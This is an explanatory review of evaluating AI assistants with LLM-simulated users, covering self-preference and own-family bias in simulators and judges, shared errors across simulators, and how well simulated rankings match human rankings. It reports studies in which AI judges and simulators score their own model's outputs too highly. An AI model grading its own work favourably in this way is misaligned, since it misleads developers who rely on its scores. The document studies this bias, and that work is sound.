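Instructions can have the opposite effect. Zhou and colleagues used a human-habits prompt to tell GPT-5 mini to push back and to show frustration after errors. The share of its messages with emotional words fell from 1.3%, which matched the human rate, to 0.7%. The score for how similar its reactions to errors were to people's fell from 73.6 to 50.1.

Basing a simulated user's objections on a real user's past behavior works better, but the simulated user can also be too insistent. Kim and colleagues had 16 people who use coding assistants read conversations between an assistant and a simulated version of themselves. Thirteen agreed that the simulated user asked for things and reacted as they would. Three found that it kept insisting on something they would have dropped.

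## What goes wrong when the simulated user and the assistant are related models?

An assistant sometimes scores higher when a related model plays the user, but this effect has been clear only when the simulated user also did the grading. When a program checked the result, related pairs did no better than unrelated ones. Using a simulator from another developer is a sensible precaution, but models from different developers still share many of their errors.

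The own-family effect is the change in an assistant's score due to sharing a developer's model line with the simulator or judge, beyond the general strength of each. The last part of the definition matters because a strong assistant does well with most simulators, including its own, and a lenient judge gives high scores to everyone. The effect could arise in three ways, and each needs different evidence:

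- An LLM judge may favor text that is familiar because it resembles the judge's own. To test this, researchers have to give the same finished conversations to related and unrelated judges, so that only the grading differs.
- Related models may understand each other more easily. If a simulated customer writes "the second one" just as the assistant would have put it, the assistant is more likely to pick the right item. Testing this takes several assistants, each paired with several simulators, and a score that doesn't depend on a judge, such as τ-bench's database check.
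- Related models may overlook the same mistakes. An assistant that misreads a refund rule will get no objection from a simulated customer that misreads it the same way. Here researchers need an independent record of what went wrong and of whether the user noticed.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

Researchers have studied self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own output, far more than the other two mechanisms. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practicing doctors. The models came in pairs from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. The researchers compared the ranks that different judges gave to the same answer:

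rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, that model's bias is 2. Writing good answers doesn't increase a model's bias, because the other judges rank those answers highly too. The average bias was 1.22 places, and all eight judges favored their own answers. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly.

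The same eight models also played the doctor in 200 conversations with a simulated patient. An unrelated model, Mistral Small 3.1, played every patient, so any favoritism had to come from the grading. The bias was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 places out of eight. A related judge can therefore bias a test with simulated users even when an unrelated model plays the user.

Some earlier estimates of self-preference were probably too high. A judge may pick its own answer because it is the best one, so counting how often this happens mixes bias with ability, as *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and attributed an average of 89.6% of the self-preference they measured to the judges' uncertainty. Half of the reported values were no longer statistically significant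 after correcting for that uncertainty.

Ansari and colleagues' measure controls for ability by holding the answer fixed, but it doesn't control for the judge's knowledge. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy. It will include that error in its answer, then rank the answer highly because it makes the same error when judging. Other judges that don't make this error will rank the answer lower. The measure would count the difference as rank bias, even though the cause is a repeated mistake rather than familiar wording.

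Familiar wording does not seem to fully explain why judges favor their own output. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked only at the texts with the lowest perplexity for each judge, where the judge's own output should have had little advantage. Judges still clearly favored their own output on a coding benchmark (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no preference) but hardly at all on a health benchmark (1.03).

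Keeping a judge from grading its own output may not prevent favoritism either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which studies preferences for models from the same family, cites work in which judges favored models that function similarly to themselves. Models from different developers could be similar in this way.

### Three models in every role

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for own-family effects in whole conversations. Its benchmark includes 38 professional consultations on subjects such as law, finance and data analysis. The simulated user opens with a vague request and gives details only when asked. Claude Opus 4.6 normally plays the user and judges the result. The researchers reran the consultations with Gemini 3.1 Pro in both roles, and then with GPT-5.4 in both. The same three models took turns as the assistant. The table shows the percentage of tasks each assistant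 passed in all three attempts.

| Assistant | Claude as user and judge | Gemini as user and judge | GPT as user and judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4 | 63.2 | 50.0 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.8 | 57.9 | 34.2 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.5 | 55.3 | 47.4 | 54.4 |
| Average | 64.9 | 58.8 | 43.9 | 55.9 |

Claude came first whether Claude, Gemini or GPT filled the other two roles. It led the runner-up by 2.6 points with Claude in those roles, 5.3 with Gemini and 2.6 with GPT. Ye and colleagues argue that a bias toward Claude would have made its lead largest when Claude filled the other roles. The argument is fair but weak, because a single task is worth 2.6 points.

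The raw scores can't be compared across columns. GPT-5.4 was a much harsher combination of user and judge than Claude, by 21 points on average, and this affected every assistant. To estimate the own-family effects, we have to remove both the assistant's general strength (its row average) and the general harshness of the user and judge (the column average):

own-family effect = score − row average − column average + overall average

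The overall average goes back in because the row and column averages each contain it, so the formula would otherwise subtract it twice. For GPT-5.4 with itself, the result is 47.4 − 54.4 − 43.9 + 55.9 = +5.0 points. The same calculation for all nine combinations gives:

| Assistant | Claude as user and judge | Gemini as user and judge | GPT as user and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | **−1.2** | −0.3 | +1.5 |
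| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.1 | **+2.3** | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.9 | −2.0 | **+5.0** |

The own-family effects, in bold, are −1.2 points for Claude, +2.3 for Gemini and +5.0 for GPT. Assistants passed 57.9% of tasks with their own model in the other roles and 54.8% with a different one, a difference of 3.1 points, or just over one task.

Some unrelated pairs are as far from zero as the related ones. For example, Gemini gained 4.1 points with Claude and lost 6.4 with GPT. Each column must also sum to zero, so the +5.0 and the −6.4 in the GPT column are not independent. The numbers would look the same whether GPT-5.4 raised its own score or lowered Gemini's by an unusual amount. With only 38 tasks, chance could also move each entry by several points.

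The sign of an effect can depend on the baseline. Ye and colleagues used the scores assistants received when Claude was the simulated user and judge. When Gemini replaced Claude in both roles, the Gemini assistant's score fell by 7.9 points and the other two assistants' scores fell by about 5.2 each, which suggests that Gemini does worse with its own family. But the Gemini assistant had scored unusually well with Claude, so it had more points to lose. When the baseline includes all three user-and-judge models, Gemini's own-family effect is slightly positive.

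More tasks would reduce the noise, but three families would still be too few to establish a general rule. There are only six ways to match three assistants one to one with three user-judges, so even if relatedness made no difference, pairing each assistant with its related user-judge would have a one in six chance of getting the highest total. That matching came second, with 66 tasks passed, compared with 67 when the Claude and Gemini assistants exchange user-judges.

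Even if the effect were reliable, it couldn't be traced to one role, because the same model always played the user and judged the conversation. GPT-5.4 may have given clearer answers to a copy of itself, or may have graded that copy more generously. Ye and colleagues replaced the user and judge together because grading old conversations with a new judge would leave the old simulated user's behavior in them. But they now have nine sets of conversations. If all three judges graded all nine sets, the 27 scores would separate the judge's effect from the simulated user's, without any new conversations.

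### When only one role changes

Studies that change the simulator and judge separately give little support to the idea that related models understand each other more easily. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) tested assistants on 51 shopping and account tasks, ten times each. Language models played the user, simulated the shop's tools, tracked changes to its records, and judged the outcome. They first replaced only the judge and then everything else.

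| Models in the other roles | GPT-5 as assistant | Gemini 2.5 Pro as assistant | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in all of them | 85.8% | 76.1% | 9.7 points |
| Gemini as judge, GPT-5 in the rest | 75.8% | 65.8% | 10.0 points |
| Gemini in all of them | 86.6% | 70.6% | 16.0 points |

GPT-5's lead grew as Gemini took over more of the test, though it should have shrunk if models favored their own family. Replacing only the judge with Gemini hardly changed the lead, because the Gemini judge scored both assistants about 10 points lower. The lead grew only when Gemini also took over as the user, the tools and the record keeper. Chuang and colleagues conclude that this rules out circular bias from using one family throughout. Two families and 51 tasks are too few to rule it out, but the results show no sign of favoritism.

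*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) describes a cleaner test of the simulator, since only the simulated user changed and a program checked the final state of the apps. The assistant watches someone use a phone and offers to help, for example by adding a meeting mentioned in an email to the calendar. The user can accept or reject each offer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Qwen 3 4B and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini each played the user in 50 scenarios, with four runs per assistant. With the same formula as before, and leaving out Gemini because it never played the user, the own-family effects are:

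| | Claude | GPT | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios completed | −3.6 | −2.1 | −3.7 |
| Offers accepted | +5.2 | +0.7 | +6.1 |

All three assistants completed slightly fewer scenarios with a related simulated user than their general strength would suggest. If related models understood each other more easily, they should have completed more. The shortfall may be partly because the Claude user was so strict that no assistant completed more than 26% of scenarios, which limited how far the strongest assistant, also Claude, could outscore the others.

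Acceptance rates, which are closer to a judgment, showed the opposite pattern. The Qwen figure probably means little, because the Qwen user accepted about three quarters of offers from every assistant, and the Qwen assistant had the lowest acceptance rate with the other two users. The Claude figure is harder to dismiss. The Claude user accepted 49.5% of Claude's offers and 34.7% of GPT-5's, a gap of 15 points, compared with 9 points when GPT-5 mini was the user. The study reports no same-model bias because Claude had the highest acceptance rate with all three users. Claude therefore came first even without a related user, but a related user could still have widened its lead.

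*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the assistant on 375 customer service tasks and changed only the simulated user. GPT-5.5's average score was highest with Gemini 3.5 Flash (79.6%) and lowest with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini (64.4%). OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini tied for the second-lowest score (72.0%). If OpenAI's models were especially good at interpreting each other's messages, GPT-5.5 should have scored highest with an OpenAI user. However, both OpenAI users were small models, which may just be worse at playing a customer. With only one assistant, the study can't separate the effect of a simulator's family from the effect of its strength.

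A single high score can mislead for the same reason. In Kantharuban and Mueller's test, GPT-5.2 did far better when an OpenAI model simulated the user than when a Gemini model did, but most of the failures with the Gemini user came from the test environment.

Using related models could also make scores steadier without making them higher. Seshadri and colleagues ran τ-bench's retail tasks with GPT-4o as the assistant and four different models as the simulated user. The success rate varied least when GPT-4o also played the user, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points over three runs, compared with 1.9 to 3.5 for the other three simulators. They suggest that closer alignment between the two models may give more stable results. The evidence is weak, because three runs are too few to measure a spread well and the matched simulator would have the smallest spread one time in four by chance alone.

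### When the simulated user keeps the score

The clearest self-bias comes from a test in which the simulated user's own feelings are the score. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, measured how well chatbots handle emotional conversations, such as comforting someone or apologizing for a mistake. After each reply, the simulator updates two numbers from 0 to 100, one for the user's negative emotion and one for the relationship with the chatbot. Each scenario defines a starting value, a good outcome and a bad outcome for both. If a number moves toward the good outcome, its score is

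score = 100 × (final value − starting value) / (good outcome − starting value)

If a user's anger starts at 75 and ends at 48, and the good outcome is 30, the score is 100 × (−27) / (−45) = 60. Movement toward the bad outcome gives a negative score, calculated the same way. The final result is the average of the scores on the two scales.

The researchers tested 15 chatbots on 213 scenarios, first with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the simulator and then with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both models were also among the 15 chatbots tested.

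| Chatbot | Score with Qwen3-Max as the user | Score with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 20.6 (3rd) | 14.8 (11th) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4 (10th) | 23.3 (2nd) |
| Average of the other 13 | 13.0 | 14.3 |

Each simulator scored its own model higher than the other simulator did. The two models averaged 22.0 when each simulated its own user and 14.6 when the other model did, a gap of about 7 points. For 12 of the other 13 chatbots, changing the simulator moved the score by 2.5 points or less. Zhu and colleagues call the larger shifts self-bias and leave out the self-scored models when they compare the two simulators' rankings. Human annotators ranked the two models 8th and 9th, which also suggests that their own simulators scored them too high.

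The remaining chatbot, MiniMax-M2.5, is related to neither simulator, yet it scored 9.2 points higher when DeepSeek simulated the user than when Qwen did. So a large shift can happen without any family connection, although it would be quite a coincidence for both self-scored models to shift this much in the expected direction.

The bias also seems to come from using the same model in both roles more than from using models of the same family. The three other Qwen models in the test scored an average of 1 point lower with Qwen3-Max as the simulated user than with DeepSeek, whereas a family bias should have raised their scores. Developers may therefore avoid most of this problem by not using the exact same model in both roles, though two simulators are too few to be sure.

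The test can't show which mechanism is responsible, because the same model plays the user and scores the replies. Easier understanding between related models seems a less likely explanation than in customer service, because there are no exact details, such as an order number, to get wrong. A model may write the kind of comfort that it also rates as comforting. This shared taste would favor the model even if the wording of each reply were unfamiliar.

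### Missing the same mistakes

No published study appears to directly test whether simulated users overlook the mistakes of related assistants more often than those of unrelated ones. Such blind spots could still be important. For example, if an assistant makes a serious error in 20% of conversations and an unrelated simulated user misses 30% of these errors, 6% of conversations contain an unnoticed error. If a related user misses 80%, the figure rises to 16%, even though the assistant makes no more errors than before.

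On τ-bench, the final database check would still catch an error that changed the wrong order. The related pair would get a lower score because the simulated user missed the chance to have the error corrected. If the simulated user or a related judge decides the score, the missed error would count as a success. The same blind spot could therefore raise or lower a score, and a test that looks only for inflated scores might miss it.

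Planting errors in an assistant's replies is the simplest way to test a user's attention. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* takes a related approach, using simulated users that approve broken work on purpose. But every model may easily spot an error that a researcher invents, so a test of shared blind spots needs errors that each assistant makes naturally. Researchers would show the same conversations, cut off after the error, to related and unrelated simulators and record which ones object. They would also have to adjust for some simulators objecting more than others, as the calculation for Claw-Eval adjusts for a harsh judge.

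The record of errors has to come from something other than a language model, because a model can miss errors. In Jain and Sandhu's study, Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the simulated users had followed their instructions, and in the telecom tasks its judgments could be checked against a log of the mock phone. In 54 conversations, the simulated user didn't take a required action, such as changing a setting. In 23 of these, the judge passed the user on every criterion that applied. Not all 23 were oversights, since the criteria didn't always cover the missing action, but in 20 of the 54 the judge passed the user on a criterion directly about that action.

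### Would a simulator from another family help?

A simulator from another family avoids the own-family effect, but a developer has to use the same one for every assistant. If each assistant in Ye and colleagues' table were tested with every available simulator except its own relatives, GPT-5.4 would average 57.9%, Claude 56.6% and Gemini 50.0%. GPT-5.4 would come first, even though Claude beat it in all three columns, because only GPT-5.4 would not be tested with the harsh GPT user and judge. Ansari and colleagues avoid this problem by using one unrelated model for every patient.

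An unrelated simulator can still be wrong about people in the same way as a related one. Adding simulators from more families won't remove a shared error, which is one that several simulators make in the same direction. Zerhoudi (2026) measured how common shared errors are, using 60 questions from international opinion surveys and real answers from 12 countries. Six models from four families (GPT, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen) answered each question repeatedly as a random person from each country. *Wrong Together* then compared the percentages of simulated and real people who chose each option.

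Write H for the percentage of people who choose an option, b for the error that all the simulators share, and iₛ for the remaining error of simulator s. The simulator's estimate is then

Xₛ = H + b + iₛ

Because b is defined as the average error, the values of iₛ average out to zero, and the average of all the simulators is H + b. Disagreement is how far each simulator is from that average:

Xₛ − average = (H + b + iₛ) − (H + b) = iₛ

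The shared error b cancels out when simulators are compared with each other, so their disagreement doesn't measure it. Suppose 40% of people agree with a statement, and the six simulators say 57%, 58%, 60%, 60%, 62% and 63%. Their average is 20 points too high. If they had said 37%, 38%, 40%, 40%, 42% and 43%, the average would be exactly right and the disagreement would be the same. A developer who gets similar results from several simulators therefore learns that the individual errors iₛ are small, but learns nothing about b.

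Zerhoudi found that 58% of the variance in the simulators' errors was shared. Of this shared part, 65% was also constant across countries, meaning that the simulators were wrong about a given answer by the same amount everywhere. The constant part cancels when researchers compare two countries, just as a simulator's error cancels between two assistants when it is equally large for both. If the shared error in country A is a + p(A), where a is the same in every country and p(A) is specific to country A, then the simulators' average gives

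X(A) − X(B) = [H(A) − H(B)] + [p(A) − p(B)]

The average error was only modestly lower for differences between countries (16.6 points) than for single percentages (19.9 points). Subtracting one country's percentage from another's cancels a, the error that is the same in both, but combines their remaining errors. Those include the shared error that varied by country, which made up 21% of the total variance.

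Disagreement between the simulators was still a useful warning of an invalid estimate, especially for differences between countries. Zerhoudi counted an estimate as invalid if it was clearly more than 10 points off. When an invalid estimate was compared with a valid one, the simulators disagreed more on the invalid one 87% of the time for differences between countries and 71% of the time for single percentages, where chance would give 50%. But agreement did not guarantee that an estimate was valid. Of the differences that could be clearly judged, 63.7% were invalid. Even after the fifth with the most disagreement went to people for checking, 54.8% of the rest were invalid.

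Choosing more varied models didn't help much. Disagreement predicted invalid differences about as well with one simulator from each family (88%) as with all six (87%). Human data did help. Zerhoudi calculated the simulators' average error on each answer in seven countries and subtracted it from their estimates for the other five, where the average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 points. Corrections taken from unrelated questions made the estimates worse (24.6 points), so the improvement came from knowing how people answered that particular question. The correction didn't change how much the simulators disagreed, because it subtracted the same amount from each simulator's estimate.

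These results all come from survey answers, and the percentages may be quite different for conversations. The same study included a small analysis of recorded dialogues in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity, and all the simulators overstated how engaged people were. Zhou and colleagues also found that general-purpose simulators from competing developers mostly make τ-bench too easy. Shared errors therefore clearly occur in conversations too, but how much of the variance they account for there is unknown.

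It is also unclear how much of the shared error would cancel in a comparison of two assistants. In the survey study, the simulators' prompts differed only in the question and the country. In a conversation, the simulator reads different messages from each assistant, and its error may depend on those messages. If simulators from every family overreacted to sales pitches as Chen's simulated parents did, the error would not cancel, because they would all favor the pushier of two sales agents.

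## Do simulated users rank assistants in the same order as people?

Simulated users usually rank clearly better assistants above clearly worse ones, as people do. Their rankings are much less reliable when assistants are close in quality, and few studies have compared enough assistants to measure how reliable the rankings are.

The main argument for using simulated users is that even if they score every assistant too high, a developer could still pick the right one as long as the ranking matches people's.

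### When wrong scores give the right order

This defense depends on the simulator's error being about equal for all the assistants compared. As before, H is an assistant's score with people and e is the simulator's error on that assistant. If people do better with A than with B, the simulator puts A first whenever

e(B) − e(A) < H(A) − H(B)

The simulator can favor B somewhat, as long as it favors B by less than A's real lead. Here is an invented case in which A leads by 8 points with people:

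| Assistant | Success with people | Simulator with similar errors | Simulator with unequal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 84% (+12) | 76% (+4) |
| B | 64% | 79% (+15) | 79% (+15) |

The first simulator favors B by 3 points, so A still leads by 5. The second favors B by 11 points, so B wins. This could easily happen if A is good at asking for missing details and B isn't. A simulator that gives both assistants those details at the start helps B more.

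Testing this condition requires people to use several assistants, and each human study on τ-bench had only one.

### Nine assistants as tutors and writing partners

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, collected 909 conversations between 107 crowdworkers and nine assistants, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two small Phi-3 models from Microsoft. There were two tasks:

- In math tutoring, workers picked a fairly hard problem, worked through it with the assistant and submitted an answer.
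- In document creation, they wrote an email or letter, a blog post or a piece of creative writing. They first answered at least six questions about what they wanted to say, so that they came to the assistant with ideas of their own.

Each assistant had about 50 conversations per task, and conversations took over 20 minutes on average. Workers then rated the interaction from 1 to 10.

GPT-4o then simulated each worker's conversation with the same assistant on the same problem or topic, and also rated the simulated conversations. A simulated conversation cost less than 3% as much as a human one. The prompts for the simplest simulators contained only the task and some background. Others added a profile drawn from the worker's real conversation, which could cover what the worker knew or wanted, how they wrote, and how they interacted (for example, how often they asked for clarification). Some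 prompts also set a range for message length.

To compare human and simulated ratings, Dou and colleagues mainly used Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of items ranked and d is the difference between an item's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0, and reversed ones −1. The table compares a simulator that has no profile and reasons before each message with one that uses the profile Dou and colleagues found best for each task.

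| | Single conversations | 27 groups | Nine assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring, no profile | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Tutoring, interaction profile | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Documents, no profile | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Documents, full profile | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

The paper's main result, a correlation of at least 0.7 on both tasks, comes from the middle column, where each of the 27 groups combines one assistant with one difficulty level or document type. A developer choosing an assistant needs the last column, where the results look good for tutoring but poor for documents. On tutoring, the simulator without a profile put only 2 of the 36 pairs of assistants in the wrong order. On documents, even the simulator with the full profile got 13 pairs wrong, compared with an average of 18 for random guessing.

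The poor result on documents may come from the human ratings rather than the simulator. People gave seven of the nine assistants average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, and only the Phi-3 models were clearly worse, at 7.45 and 5.92. When two workers rated the same assistant on the same topic, their ratings differed by more than one point 42% of the time, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. With 51 conversations each, the average ratings of seven equally good assistants would typically span about half a point by chance, more than the 0.37 points observed. The human ratings therefore contain almost no real order among those seven for the simulator to reproduce. Tutoring ratings ranged from 5.6 to 8.4, so their order was meaningful.

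The choice of statistic can hide this problem. Pearson's correlation, which uses the size of the ratings and not just their order, was 0.93 for the same nine assistants with the full document profile, mostly because people and the simulator both rated the Phi-3 models far below the rest.

### What user profiles added

Profiles helped most in the middle column, where they raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 on tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 on documents. Part of that gain came from shorter messages. A simulator given only a length range, without a profile, reached 0.66 on tutoring and 0.71 on documents.

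The evidence that profiles help rank the nine assistants is mixed. The interaction profile increased the number of wrongly ordered pairs on tutoring from 2 to 5, while the full profile reduced it on documents from 15 to 13. Profiles looked more useful when Dou and colleagues compared ratings of the finished document instead of the interaction. For those ratings, the full profile raised the correlation across assistants from 0.57 to 0.90. But adding a length range to that profile lowered the correlation to 0.63, so with nine assistants a small change in the prompt can undo most of the gain.

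The profiles may also contain information that a real test wouldn't have. Each one came from a worker's conversation with the same assistant that the simulator then talked to. If a bad tutor confused a worker, the profile might describe a confused student, and the simulator would act confused with the same tutor. Its ratings would then track people's more closely, even if it didn't react to the tutor as a person would.

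Using the same profiles for every assistant avoids this. Dou and colleagues did this for 18 assistants, including newer ones such as GPT-5, but had no human ratings of the newer ones to check the ranking against. On documents, 17 of the 18 received simulated interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10, so their order may mean little.

Using GPT-4o as the judge explains only some of the disagreement with people. When it rated the real conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 on tutoring and 0.89 on documents across the 27 groups. The drop from 0.89 to 0.70 on documents therefore came mainly from replacing the person in the conversation with a simulated user.

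### Which human ranking?

People's rankings of assistants can differ depending on what is measured. Workers gave Phi-3 medium the second-lowest rating as a tutor (5.67), but 79% of those who used it submitted a correct answer, the highest share for any of the nine assistants. That share comes from only 33 conversations, and a tutor that gives too much away can lead people to correct answers without teaching them much. Still, a simulator that perfectly matched one of these rankings would get the other badly wrong.

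*GAUGE* (2026) found that approval was unrelated to task success in customer service, much as Zhou and colleagues found on τ-bench. A developer could therefore validate both a simulator and a judge against customers' satisfaction and still choose the assistant that solves fewer problems.

### The leaders are harder to order

EIBench, which scores chatbots by how the simulated user feels in emotional conversations, also has a human ranking. Zhu and colleagues had 42 annotators play the users. In each of 4,416 comparisons, an annotator chatted with two anonymous chatbots side by side and chose the one that handled the situation better. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

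The human ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the ranking from Qwen3-Max as the simulated user, and 0.70 with the ranking from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both figures leave out the simulator's own model, so each covers 14 chatbots. This is good agreement overall, but much of it comes from separating strong chatbots from weak ones. The human and Qwen3-Max rankings have the same nine chatbots at the top, but the correlation among those nine is only about 0.35.

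Any correlation tends to fall when the weakest entries are left out, and some of the human differences are too small to trust. Others are not. People gave Gemini 3 Flash a rating of 1606 and Kimi K2.6 a rating of 1478. Under the Elo formula,

chance that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

people would prefer Gemini 3 Flash about 68% of the time. Both simulators put Kimi ahead. Zhu and colleagues read some of the dialogues and found that Kimi sometimes let its inner monologue slip into a reply, which several annotators found unnatural. The Gemini models often spoke as if they were on the user's side, and the simulators seem to have given this less credit than people did.

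A study with only four chatbots had a similar problem at the top. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, asked 530 people from 52 countries to compare versions of Meta's Llama. People ranked them in this order:

1. A version fine-tuned on many people's preferences, with an adjustment for the individual user.
2. A version fine-tuned on the pooled preferences alone.
3. The ordinary version.
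4. A version that received a description of the user in its prompt.

GPT-4o then played each participant, held its own conversations with the four versions and ranked them. It reproduced the human order, and its estimates of how strongly users favored each version correlated at 0.98 with people's. In a second test, GPT-4o ranked the versions from the participants' real conversations. The correlation rose to 0.99, but the top two versions changed places. People's rankings didn't clearly separate those two (p = 0.31), although their ratings slightly favored the first.

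GPT-4o got the overall order right despite being poor at predicting individuals, because random errors about individuals mostly average out over 1,855 comparisons. After its own conversations, its first choice matched the participant's 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 68.8% of the time.

Systematic errors don't average out unless the study design makes them affect every version equally. GPT-4o ranked the first version in its list best 44.9% of the time and the last one only 7.2%. That bias is much larger than the real differences between the versions, since people's first choices after a single reply ranged only from 17.7% to 31.8%. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the list each time, so every version got the same benefit. With a fixed order, the bias could have decided the winner. Shuffling doesn't remove a simulator's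 bias toward one assistant's style.

### When one simulator replaces another

Human rankings are expensive, so developers often check whether the order changes when they switch simulators. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, tested four models on τ²-bench with three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as the simulated user. One of the four was an earlier version of their own model, also called Rufus-Air. These are the success rates on retail tasks:

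| Assistant | Sonnet 4 as user | Sonnet 4.5 as user | Sonnet 5 as user | Change from Sonnet 4 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rufus-Air | 69.1% | 84.6% | 86.6% | +17.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 68.2% | 82.2% | 86.4% | +18.2 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 68.4% | 73.7% | 75.7% | +7.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 57.0% | 74.8% | 80.7% | +23.7 |

The models' order changed less than their scores. The four models form six pairs in each of the retail, airline and telecom domains, or 18 in all, and switching between any two simulators reversed at most three of them. Rufus-Air always came first in retail, and the telecom order never changed. Some of that stability is unsurprising, because Rufus-Air led the runner-up in telecom by at least 17 points. First place did change in airline tasks, where the leaders were closer. In retail, switching simulators moved GLM-4.5-Air from 11.4 points behind INTELLECT-3 to 5.0 points ahead.

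These scores also provide a partial test of the equal-error condition without any human data. An assistant's score with people doesn't depend on the simulator, so it cancels when two simulated scores are subtracted:

S₅(A) − S₄(A) = [H(A) + e₅(A)] − [H(A) + e₄(A)] = e₅(A) − e₄(A)

The last column of the table therefore shows how much the simulator's error changed for each assistant. If each simulator's error were the same for every assistant, all four changes would be equal, apart from chance. But GLM-4.5-Air gained 16.4 points more than INTELLECT-3, so at least one simulator must favor one of these assistants over the other by 8.2 points or more. The scores can't show which simulator has this bias, or how people would rank the assistants.

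A stable order would not settle that question either, because all three simulators come from one developer and may share its models' tendencies. Even simulators from different developers can share an error, and comparing them with each other won't reveal it. On EIBench, the Qwen and DeepSeek simulators' rankings correlated more closely with each other (0.93) than either did with the human ranking. Both wrongly put Kimi ahead of Gemini 3 Flash, so using one simulator to check the other would have made a developer more confident in that mistake.

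Switching simulators is still a useful way to find fragile results. It also shows that a gap between two published scores could come entirely from the simulators, so developers shouldn't compare scores from different ones. Chang and colleagues warn that the τ²-bench scores they took from other sources used a different simulated user or didn't name one.

### How much a rank correlation proves

A perfect ranking of a few assistants is weak evidence. Three assistants can be ordered in only six ways, so a simulator that guesses will match people one time in six. With four assistants, as in Kirk and colleagues' study, it will do so one time in 24. For larger groups, an approximate 95% interval for a rank correlation is

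tanh(artanh(ρ) ± 1.96 × √(1.06 / (n − 3)))

The functions artanh and tanh convert the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly symmetrical, and then back again. The results above have these intervals:

| Comparison with people | Assistants | Correlation | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring, no profile | 9 | 0.97 | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| Tutoring, interaction profile | 9 | 0.88 | 0.51 to 0.98 |
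| Documents, full profile | 9 | 0.37 | −0.41 to 0.84 |
| EIBench, Qwen3-Max as user | 14 | 0.82 | 0.50 to 0.94 |
| EIBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro as user | 14 | 0.70 | 0.25 to 0.90 |

Only the first result clearly establishes close agreement. The 0.37 on documents is compatible with a good simulator and with a useless one.

Other studies are similarly imprecise. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared their simulator's ranking of ten search systems with one based on assessors' relevance judgments. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.56, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.85. The two rankings therefore agreed on somewhere between 56% and 93% of pairs. On another collection, the simulator ranked one system 10th of 14, while the assessors' judgments put it 3rd. The best of six simulators in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* reached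 a τ of 0.67 with nine assistants. *SimEval-IR* (2026) ranked ten search systems and found that leaving out any one simulator didn't change the winner, but systems in the middle moved noticeably.

Close competitors would remain difficult even with many more assistants in the study. Suppose a simulator's errors vary from assistant to assistant with a standard deviation of 5 points. The retail scores imply roughly this figure if the errors of Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 5 are independent. The difference between two assistants' errors then has a standard deviation of about 7 points (5 × √2), and if the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of a wrong order is:

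| Better assistant's real lead | Chance that the simulator reverses it |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.2% |
| 10 points | 8% |
| 5 points | 24% |
| 2 points | 39% |

When a set of assistants ranges from very weak to very strong, most pairs resemble those in the first two rows, so the correlation can be high. A developer comparing this month's version of an assistant with last month's is more likely to have a pair like those in the last two rows. Running more simulated conversations would make each score more precise but wouldn't reduce these chances, because the simulator would repeat the same error every time.

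## Does a more human-like simulated user give more accurate results?

A more human-like simulated user only sometimes gives more accurate results. In the most direct test so far, most attempts to make a simulator more human-like made the assistant's measured success rate less accurate, often because the simulated user stopped doing its own part of the task. Training a simulator on how people handle the same kind of task looks more promising.

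### Personas, profiles and fine-tuning

Developers have three main ways to make a simulator more realistic:

- They can write a persona, a short description of the person to play, into the prompt.
- They can extract a profile from a real user's conversations. RealUserSim, as Kantharuban and Mueller describe it, has a language model turn chat logs into profiles with demographic details, instructions on how to behave, and examples of the user's messages. A prompted simulator then plays that user.
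- They can fine-tune a model on users' messages, so that it learns how people write without instructions.

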